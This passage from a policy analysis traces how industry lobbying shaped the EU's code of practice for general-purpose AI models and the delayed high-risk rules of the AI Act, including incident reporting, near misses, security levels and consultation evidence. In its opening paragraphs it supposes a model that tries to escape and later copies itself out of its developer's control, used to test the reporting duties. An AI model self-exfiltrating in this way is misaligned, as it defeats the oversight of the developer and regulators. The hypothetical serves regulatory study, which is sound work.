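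Microsoft argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. This is a good argument against a general duty to report near misses, because the Act's definition requires harm. It is weaker against the third draft, because Article 55 requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents", and an earlier failed attempt is plainly relevant to a later successful one. Microsoft also argued that an unclear duty would take staff away from real incidents. That is a reasonable concern for a company with millions of users, some of whom try to misuse its model every day, but a precise definition could have addressed it.

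In the final code, developers must report patterns connected to a serious incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". Near misses had previously been a required item themselves, but are now only an example of what developers might report under this requirement. The developer of the model that copied itself out would still have to report the first attempt if it was part of a pattern that its monitoring had detected, but an isolated attempt might go unreported. Microsoft thus got some of what it asked for, though the final code gives no reason for the change, and other respondents may have wanted it too.

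The code also mentions near misses in a requirement that does not depend on harm. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if something, such as a near miss, seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If the first attempt showed that the model was more inclined to escape than the developer had believed, the developer should therefore tell the AI Office, even if no second attempt followed. But the developer judges for itself whether its reasons have been seriously undermined, and it has a "reasonable" time to act, with no fixed deadline.

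### Where companies gained more

Developers won more freedom over work they do themselves. The second and third drafts tied protection of a model's weights to SL3, one of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL3 should stop well-resourced criminals and insiders but not necessarily foreign governments. Microsoft called the second draft's security expectations too prescriptive and asked for "more risk-based and outcome-oriented security measures".

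In the final code, each signatory sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Signatories may replace many of the listed protections with others that achieve the same aim. The German digital trade body Bitkom welcomed the focus on results over specific methods, saying this gave developers more freedom and suited a fast-changing field.

The drafters also removed all numerical targets for internal testing from the third draft because companies could meet them on paper without improving safety. The second draft had suggested that the engineering hours spent on bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities should reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. Microsoft complained that such percentages would lock in current methods and discourage automation. After providers complained about paperwork, the drafters also cut back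 six-monthly reviews of companies' safety frameworks, and the final code normally requires one every 12 months. But developers must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The drafters were willing to let companies choose their own security and testing methods, but not to let them decide freely whether outsiders should test their models.

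| Duty | What companies asked for | How the drafts changed | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Providers: no strict mandate. Microsoft: encourage it only | Required in the first draft, in some cases in the second, by default in the third | Required unless the model is similarly safe to a compliant one or no qualified evaluator can be appointed |
| Access after release | Microsoft: no "non-restrictive" access | The third draft removed the phrase and accepted API access | Free access for evaluators, including to the least protected version, unless the model is similarly safe |
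| Evaluators' time and resources | Microsoft: no duty to provide set resources | More detail in the third draft, with 20 business days as an example | Developers must tell the AI Office what they provided before release |
| Serious incidents | Respondents generally: clearer deadlines | The third draft introduced fixed deadlines | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Near misses | Microsoft: remove or make voluntary | Encouraged in the second draft, required in the third if an incident followed | An example of a pattern to report, and a possible reason to update the model report |
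| Security | Microsoft: more flexible measures | The second and third drafts used RAND's SL3 | Each company sets its own goal within limits |

The evidence that objections caused a change is strongest where the drafters said so, as they did for "non-restrictive" access and the later start of external assessment. They published no notes explaining the changes in the final commitments, so for changes made after March 2025, such as those to near misses, the only evidence of influence is that the new text matches a request.

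### Criticism from the other side

Advocates of stricter rules thought the drafters were conceding too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that took part in three of the four working groups, said the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" (CAIDP). Its complaints included weaker transparency. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

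Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of relying on separate checks of every vehicle that uses them. The comparison supports placing duties on developers. Microsoft wanted the code to cover only what developers can assess in the model itself and to leave the products built on it to other parts of the Act. Both views accept duties at the level of the model, but they differ on harms such as manipulation, which Microsoft said depend largely on how a company builds a model into a product. It wanted to move manipulation from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list they would be encouraged to consider.

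### Did the providers have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" of drafting the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. In June 2025 they took a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, after accusing the Commission of failing to respond (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

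Providers had their own workshops, including one before the first draft, and the drafters openly listed these among the features of the process. There is a practical case for such workshops, because companies that train large models know things about testing and security that few others do, and they would have to carry out the commitments. The Commission also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. The drafters described themselves as "independent AI experts" in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they had told participants that they were selected partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. That claim is relevant to the complaint about conflicts of interest, but not to whether everyone had equal access to the drafters.

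The lobby register gives some idea of how much lobbying took place outside the surveys. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024) records that Google's German subsidiary sent six papers on the code to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025, one of them 102 pages long. Few charities could produce that much material for one national government. Google said it wanted the code to contain workable duties consistent with the Act.

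The drafts only partly support the idea that this access determined the outcome. The first draft appeared three weeks after the providers' workshop and contained the broadest version of the external testing duty. Providers then won exemptions but did not get the duty made voluntary. They were more successful on security and internal assessment, where they had more technical knowledge and fewer outsiders had something specific to lose.

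### Who signed and who refused

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code, joining Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in supporting it, according to PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns* (2025). Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm AI development in Europe. Its statement did not mention external evaluation or incident reporting, so on that evidence Google is coded *does not address* for both.

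Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires external evaluation and incident reports, as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling them "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and singling out copyright. For xAI at least, the safety duties were easier to accept than the rest of the code.

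Meta refused to sign any part of the code. At the end of July, it was the only large American technology company to have refused, according to *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025). Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Microsoft had said much the same about the third draft but signed the final version, which met some of its requests but kept the duty it had most clearly wanted to make optional. A company that signs prefers the code as a whole to the alternatives, but may still oppose some of the duties in it.

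Alternatives to signing the code became less attractive on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers apply whether or not a company has signed. Meta avoided a commitment to give outside researchers regular access to its models, but it can't refuse the Commission's evaluators without risking a fine.

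## EU high-risk rules: incident reporting guidance and the delay of 2025 and 2026

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as a firm that sells a tool for screening job applications, have separate duties under the AI Act. In 2025 the European Commission asked for views on how these providers should report serious incidents and on how to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act.

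By then the Act had been in force for a year. Commission guidance could not abolish the reporting duty, so a company that disliked the duty could only argue for a narrower reading of it. The simplification exercise could change the law, and German industry used it to ask for a delay of at least two years.

### What providers must report

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. If the provider doesn't know the country, it should report to the authority in the country where the deployer has its business address, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

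A provider cannot wait for proof that its system caused the harm. Under the official wording of *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider learns of the incident:

| What happened | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
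| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report but must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for instance by changing log files, until it has informed the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

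A deployer, such as a hospital or bank, that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission proposed to interpret as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, which could be difficult for a bank that has never examined the system's internal workings.

The guidance does not cover developers of general-purpose models, who must report incidents, and sometimes near misses, to the AI Office. This duty also has gaps. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

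### A wrongly refused benefit

The hardest cases are those in which an AI system harms someone through a human decision. Suppose a city council uses an AI tool to flag doubtful housing benefit claims. The tool wrongly flags a woman's claim, a caseworker trusts it and refuses the claim, and the woman falls behind with her rent.

The tool's mistake counts as an incident because the Commission lists misclassifications among its examples. It also counts as a cause, because the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred without the incident, and the caseworker would otherwise have paid. This holds even though a person made the final decision. In a similar example from the Commission, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and they are denied a loan. The Commission's test is broader than the abandoned AI Liability Directive, which seemed to exclude harm from a human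 decision when the AI had only given advice.

However, the provider has to report the mistake only if it led to one of the harms in the Act's definition. A refused claim is not an injury or damage to property. It could breach EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission reads the Act narrowly and would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights).

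| Variation on the case | Does the provider have to report it under the draft? |
|---|---|
| The tool misreads one woman's rent | Probably not. It is one error, and it may not breach any rule on fundamental rights |
| The tool marks her down because of her ethnicity | Probably not, unless it treats many others the same way |
| The tool marks down everyone from certain neighbourhoods | Yes, within 15 days |
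| The tool does this in three countries at the same time | Yes, and probably within 2 days |
| She cannot afford heating, falls ill and goes to hospital | Possibly, within 15 days, as indirect harm to health |

The credit-scoring example is therefore confusing. It shows that a wrongly refused loan can be indirect harm, but according to the text that follows, a single refusal normally needs no report.

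The Commission defended the limit by arguing that without it, authorities would receive reports that required no action. That is a real risk with a tool that handles thousands of claims a week. But the Commission also describes the duty as an early warning system, and the limit delays the warning until discrimination has reached a large scale. The limit also leaves the provider to decide when scattered complaints amount to a pattern.

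The hospital case raises the opposite problem, because the draft accepts "secondary effects" without specifying how remote they may be. A caseworker, a landlord, an energy bill and perhaps a cold winter come between the tool's mistake and the woman's illness, so a company could reasonably ask the Commission for a cut-off point. The provider would probably never hear of such a case, though, since neither the hospital nor the council would have much reason to connect the illness with the software.

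The Commission bases its narrow reading on the word "serious". The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious but does not repeat the word for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission reasoned that these breaches must also be serious because the Act calls all of these events "serious incidents". It took this position before the consultation opened, so comparing the draft with a later version would not show this limit, which may be the largest on the duty, or whether anyone had asked for it.

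### Reporting the same event twice

Other EU laws may also require a report when an AI system fails. If software that manages a water network breaks down, the water company may have to warn the cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and file a final report within a month of that notification. Banks and insurers have similar duties when their computer systems fail.

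The AI Act limits its reporting duty where an equivalent one exists, to avoid duplication. In the Commission's reading, an incident involving AI used to run critical infrastructure would have to be reported under Article 73 only if it violated fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives the example of a system that decides whose electricity to cut in a shortage and systematically chooses poorer areas. The same limit applies to medical devices. Makers of lifts and toys might still have to report the same incident twice, and the Commission promised to deal with that later.

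The exemption saves paperwork, but it can make repeated failures harder to detect. The water company files the cybersecurity report, while a different firm may have supplied the AI. If the same software then fails at a second water company, the authority responsible for AI may not know about the first failure unless the cybersecurity authority has passed on the report.

### What the consultation could show

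The consultation on the draft ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act had required the finished guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was almost eight weeks late. The draft was also visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in an ellipsis and a sentence on when a provider must communicate with a notified body that broke off after a colon.

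The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* had one section on definitions, one on practical cases, two on overlaps with other laws and one on the reporting template. None covered whether the reporting duty should exist. Respondents ticked a box to agree or disagree with the Commission's examples. Anyone who disagreed had 500 characters, roughly 80 words, to explain why, and 1,500 characters to suggest further examples.

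The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, objected to these limits. Pandit (2025), in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, called the character limit "extremely short" and published an expanded version of the group's answers. The published document therefore differs from the group's submission, since it contains more than the form allowed.

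Industry's view is harder to establish. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported "broad industry criticism" of undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, but it named no company and did not say how the critics wanted them defined. Companies that object to vague terms may want certainty, a narrower duty or both. Without a named respondent and a specific request, the criticism cannot be given a position code.

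The Commission said it might publish the contributions to its consultation, but respondents could ask to remain anonymous. The AI Office would summarize the contributions using aggregated data and no direct quotes, so its summary may hide companies' views, as the British government's did in 2024.

Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had apparently not issued it by early December 2026, so there is no final text to compare with the responses. Meanwhile, lawmakers changed the timetable for the rules the guidance was meant to explain.

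### The request to stop the clock

In *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for "at least 24 months" more for all the high-risk rules. The paper is dated 15 July, before the Commission's call for evidence on digital simplification. The delay would have moved the start of the rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as recruitment and credit, from August 2026 to August 2028, and of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2029. BDI also wanted two more years for the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to take effect 18 days after the paper's date.

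Its main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets out requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure the accuracy of a tool that ranks job applicants or what result is good enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, a provider has to devise its own method and may learn only from an inspector or a court that the method was inadequate. BDI predicted that many companies would postpone investment in high-risk AI rather than take that chance.

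Missing standards can also change who assesses a system. Providers of remote biometric identification and some manufacturers of regulated products can assess themselves only if they have standards or equivalent specifications to apply. Until those exist, they need an outside assessment by one of the notified bodies that Renda and colleagues had found to be scarce.

Industry's argument has substance, since the EU's lawmakers later accepted that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs. Companies had little control over national governments' delays.

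Companies had more influence over the standards. The Dutch research organisation SOMO said in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the AI Act leaves key details to private standards bodies, which industry often dominates and which take important decisions behind closed doors. If that is right, some of the companies that benefit from a delay could also help to prolong it. SOMO also traced the Act's reliance on standards to industry's influence on an expert group that advised the Commission from 2018. That is harder to show, because the EU had long regulated products such as machinery and toys in the same way, and the Commission could have copied its own model without any lobbying.

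Industry's presence also does not prove that anyone deliberately slowed the work. The task was new to standards bodies, which usually deal with matters such as cable strength. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that this was the first time the EU had used standards for fundamental rights. Outsiders still find it difficult to check what happened. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these bodies develop AI standards.

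The argument for waiting for technical standards is weakest for incident reporting. A provider can know that a patient has died without a technical standard. To report the death, it needs a definition, a deadline, an address and a form, and the Commission had supplied at least drafts of all four by September 2025. Standards have some bearing on reporting, because the Commission defines a malfunction partly by comparison with the performance promised in the provider's technical documentation, which standards would guide. But this would affect borderline cases, such as a modest fall in accuracy, much more than deaths or hospital admissions. Lawmakers could have started incident reporting on time and delayed only the requirements that depend on standards.

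### From the proposal to the final law

On 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after the consultation on incident reporting closed, the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a proposed law that would amend many provisions at once. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* opens with its commitment to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, priorities that had also helped to end the AI Liability Directive.

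The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. They would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that confirmation and to AI in products 12 months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Parliament and the member states kept those last two dates and dropped the floating mechanism. Their negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules so that the necessary standards and support would be ready, according to a Parliament press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, which Garrigues'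 *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called "the very last minute".

The table compares BDI's requests with the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | BDI's request | Start date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk: stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 24 months later | 2 December 2027, 16 months later |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Remove these products from the Act; otherwise 24 months later | 2 August 2028, 12 months later; machinery moves to its own law |
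| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 24 months later | No change |

Industry got two thirds of the extra time it wanted for stand-alone systems, half for products and none for general-purpose models. Fixed dates let companies and authorities plan in a way a floating date would not. The regulation's preamble gives much the same reasons as BDI: late standards and late national authorities. But these facts were public, and the Commission had already committed to simplification, so the similarity does not prove that BDI or anyone else persuaded lawmakers.

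#### Whether Article 73 applies now

Lawmakers postponed the three sections of the Act that define high-risk systems, set requirements for them and impose most of the duties on the companies involved. Article 73, which contains the incident reporting duty, is in a different chapter, and lawmakers did not mention it when they changed the dates. In September 2026, the online copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 came into force.

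The duty has formally applied since August, but it probably has no practical effect yet. The rules that make a system "high-risk" do not apply until December 2027, so until then a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The deployer's duty to alert the provider has also been postponed. If the council in the benefits case noticed today that its tool was discriminating, nothing in the Act would clearly require it to tell the provider, or the provider to tell an authority. Lawmakers did not explain in the regulation's preamble whether they intended this.

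The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will report to the AI Office in Brussels, which must pass the information to a national authority. The same applies to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. For example, a large developer that sold a recruitment tool built on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a small firm that built a similar tool on another company's model would report to a national authority. The draft guidance predates the change and needs correcting on this point.

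#### Systems that escape the rules for good

The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system on the market before the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 but now moves with the new start dates, so the exemption will also cover stand-alone systems launched in the 16 months after that date and products launched in the two years after it.

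According to the preamble, one unit is enough to qualify for the exemption. If a company sells a single copy of a credit-scoring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software that changes every few weeks may soon lose the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve old systems. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the council's benefits tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a bank's loan-scoring tool might never have to.

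#### What lawmakers tightened

The Omnibus made concessions to industry, but it also gave the AI Office the power to inspect companies' premises, order them to give access to their AI systems, and appoint independent experts to help it. These powers cover the systems for which the Office is now solely responsible. Daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover.

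Lawmakers also strengthened the position of small providers that have to answer for models they did not build. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and national authorities can now fine it if it fails to do so. The law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and requires makers of general image tools to take reasonable measures against this use.

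BDI wanted regulated products removed from the Act, but the final law removed only machinery. The Commission must still write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, including a version of the duty to report serious incidents. For other products, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission may limit particular requirements where an existing law gives at least equal protection. BDI also asked lawmakers to exempt AI that companies supply within their own corporate group, apart from uses that affect employees. The final law does not include this exemption.

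The National Law Review warned organisations not to regard the Omnibus as "a broad pause". EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that other parts of the Act went ahead on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing it. In November, civil society groups were still worried enough to urge EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

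### When a request for delay is opposition

None of the five position codes is specifically for requests to postpone a binding duty. The closest is *asks to narrow*, which fits because the rules exempt existing systems, so a later start permanently reduces the number of systems the duty covers. But this code does not distinguish companies that accept the duty and need more time from those that hope it never takes effect.

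One way to tell them apart is to check whether the stated reason fits the duty. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone accuracy requirements but not incident reports. A respondent worried only about standards could have proposed that reporting start on time. BDI's chapter on AI instead asked for a delay to the high-risk requirements as a whole and did not discuss incident reporting, so BDI is coded *does not address* on that duty. Elsewhere in the paper, it asked the EU to cut and simplify reporting across its digital laws, with a common system for cybersecurity incidents.

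BDI's 24-month delay would have ended on a known date, but BDI also proposed, for digital laws in general, that the EU postpone or ease them until 36 months after standards were available. Under that formula, the delay would last until 2031 if standards arrived in 2028, and forever if they never arrived. A company that fully accepts a duty has little reason to want an open-ended delay, particularly when companies help to write the standards that would end it.

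The other requests in the same document matter more than either. BDI wanted more time for regulated products because the standards were late, but it also wanted those products removed from the Act because existing product laws already covered them. Publishing the standards would not resolve the second complaint. For these products, the delay looks like a fallback in case they were not removed from the Act. But BDI accepted that sector laws could include AI requirements where necessary, if those requirements did not go beyond the Act. Its position on the high-risk requirements is therefore still *asks to narrow* rather than *opposes*.

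On stand-alone systems, BDI looks more like a respondent that needed time. It did not ask to remove recruitment or credit scoring from the Act, and even its proposed exemption for corporate groups left the rules on recruitment and performance evaluation in place. It also wrote that simplification must not reduce people's rights. BDI was direct when it wanted a law dropped altogether. In the same paper, it asked the EU to stop work on the AI Liability Directive "immediately", five months after the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

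What companies do before December 2027 will be better evidence of whether they accept the duties than what they wrote in 2025. A provider that accepts them can use the time to prepare its documentation, test its system against draft standards and set up a way for customers to report incidents. It could also report serious incidents voluntarily, since the Commission has already published a draft form. If the same organisations ask for another postponement once the standards are ready, missing standards will no longer explain the request.

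## How far submissions show what firms want and what they change

German industry asked for two more years before the high-risk rules applied, and lawmakers later granted part of that time. The request may not show what companies really wanted, because a firm can leave that out of its submission. It also may not have caused the delay, since lawmakers may have had their own reasons for granting it.

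### Who answers, and for whom

According to Rossi and Stack (2023), businesses often dominate the substantive comments on proposed US rules, and many proposals draw no comments from individual citizens or groups that represent the public. Consultations on AI can draw a different mix. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno examined a 2024 NTIA request about open models that drew 326 responses, 74% of them from individuals and 9% from firms. In Colombia, 73 people answered a consultation on an AI roadmap, and 57.5% of them came from academia. If most respondents favoured a duty, that would mainly reflect the views of private citizens in the American case and academics in the Colombian one.

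Companies also choose whether to respond, and those that find a draft acceptable have little reason to pay lawyers to say so. Submissions therefore probably overstate how many companies object. They can understate the number when a firm leaves an unpopular objection to its trade body. Twelve trade bodies signed the January 2025 statement against the AI Liability Directive, for example, so no company had to put its own name to it. SOMO alleges that large technology companies make extensive use of trade bodies, law firms and think tanks to shape legislation, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. But firms may simply use trade bodies because these employ specialist lawyers and the members share the cost. Internal records, such as members' comments on a draft statement, would show which firms wanted the objection, but trade bodies rarely publish them.

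Some organisations also write submissions to prepare for a court challenge. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research on US rulemaking in which organised interests sent huge comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A company that raises ten objections to a proposed rule may care about only two of them but want the other eight available in court. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a firm opposes a rule. This problem matters less for a request for information, which creates no binding rule to challenge.

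### What companies asked for in private

Companies' public positions can be checked against unpublished papers they sent to officials. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) disclosed a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act that OpenAI gave to European officials in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It wanted lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also asked for freedom to make quick safety updates without a long official assessment first, and for lighter treatment of uses such as drafting job descriptions.

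Perrigo contrasted the paper with the public statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who toured world capitals in 2023 calling for global regulation. That May, Altman had told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI replied that officials had requested the 2022 paper, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The paper was friendly in tone, and in it OpenAI wrote that it shared the EU's aim of increasing public trust in AI and expected the Act to be a key means of achieving it.

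The paper and Altman's testimony contradict each other less than the headline suggests. Altman testified eight months after the paper, and ChatGPT launched in between. A company can also consistently want licences for the most powerful systems and light rules for GPT-3. The paper is more revealing about existing products, because OpenAI asked to narrow a specific set of duties that was about to cover what it was already selling. A Commission source told Perrigo that, at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI had not described what good regulation would look like.

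Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* covers papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta gave to EU governments during the final negotiations in 2023. The campaign group obtained them from the Swedish government and published them in full. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Meta sent a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside the positions of the three EU institutions. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the requirements for foundation models, and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market.

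In October 2023 Microsoft publicly supported a licensing regime for frontier models. This does not conflict with its private request, because an official body could issue a licence based on a company's own tests. But someone who read only the public statement might have expected Microsoft to welcome outside examiners.

Microsoft wanted outside testing to remain optional in both its reply to NIST and its later paper on the EU's code. That consistency made the two documents a better guide, and it suggests that Microsoft's formal requests on this duty matched what it wanted.

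Corporate Europe Observatory's article contains no reply from the three companies to its criticisms. When the Business and Human Rights Centre later invited them to answer similar allegations about the Digital Omnibus, none of them responded, though their silence doesn't confirm the allegations.

Written submissions are also only part of what firms tell governments. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to 12 October, and two thirds were with companies or trade bodies. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with such groups. Providers also had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU's code. The meeting counts show whom policymakers met, but not what they discussed.

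### Do firms keep voluntary promises?

Companies often asked governments to leave testing and outside scrutiny voluntary. What they did after making voluntary promises gives some evidence of how seriously to take their support for voluntary measures.

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, to share information about risks, to protect model weights, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source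 and a quotation each time. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13%. The average for third-party reporting was only 34%. The two indicators for that commitment were whether a company offered bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems. The companies earned 11 of the 32 available points, and eight of them earned none.

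The 34% figure does not measure external evaluation or the reporting of serious incidents to a regulator. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without disclosing it and still scored zero. This is a serious problem for scores on the security of model weights, where firms have good reason to say little, but a smaller one for bounties, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports.

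The paper's summary gives the average score for weight security as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none of the other five earned all three points, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which all asked governments to keep testing voluntary, had some of the highest scores. This makes their support for the practices more believable. But a voluntary scheme has to work for the rest of the industry too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged only about 40%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

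Even a high score does not show that the promises changed what companies did, since Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without them. A submission coded *supports as voluntary* is therefore weak evidence that developers will adopt the practice, especially smaller ones.

### What commenters give regulators

A submission might change a rule by giving officials new information. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea by measuring how much evidence was cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American AI dockets.

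The researchers first marked the citations in 101 comments by hand, which gave them 4,813 passages to check a language model's results against. They then had the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, find hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists in every comment. Its accuracy on citations was between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means it missed nothing and invented nothing. They sorted the sources into research, law, government documents and websites. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length, allowing for differences between dockets and between organisations.

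| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade bodies and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses cited research articles less than every group except individuals, and universities cited them at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between companies and other groups in how often they cited their own work, although they had expected companies to do so more. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations of several types.

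These results count against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues pointed out that firms can also use lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They thought the sparse citations fit badly with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and suspected those calls could be a way to delay rules.

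A citation count is a narrow measure of evidence, however. A developer that describes how its own model failed a test may cite nothing and still tell a regulator more than a university that cites twenty papers. But nobody else can check the developer's claim, as with Microsoft's unsourced estimate of what red teaming costs. Tran and colleagues did not examine what commenters used each citation for. They also could not measure how citations affected officials, because many of the dockets had not led to any regulation.

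### Do comments change rules?

Most of the evidence on influence comes from American rules on other subjects. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, as Tran and colleagues report. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping control of the policy.

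The law gives agencies good reason to answer comments even when they don't change the rule. About a decade ago the Supreme Court described responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Levin (2025) explains. An agency risks having a court overturn its rule if it ignores a serious objection, but it may be safe if it answers the objection and changes nothing. A company named throughout the explanation of a final rule may therefore have had very little effect on the rule itself.

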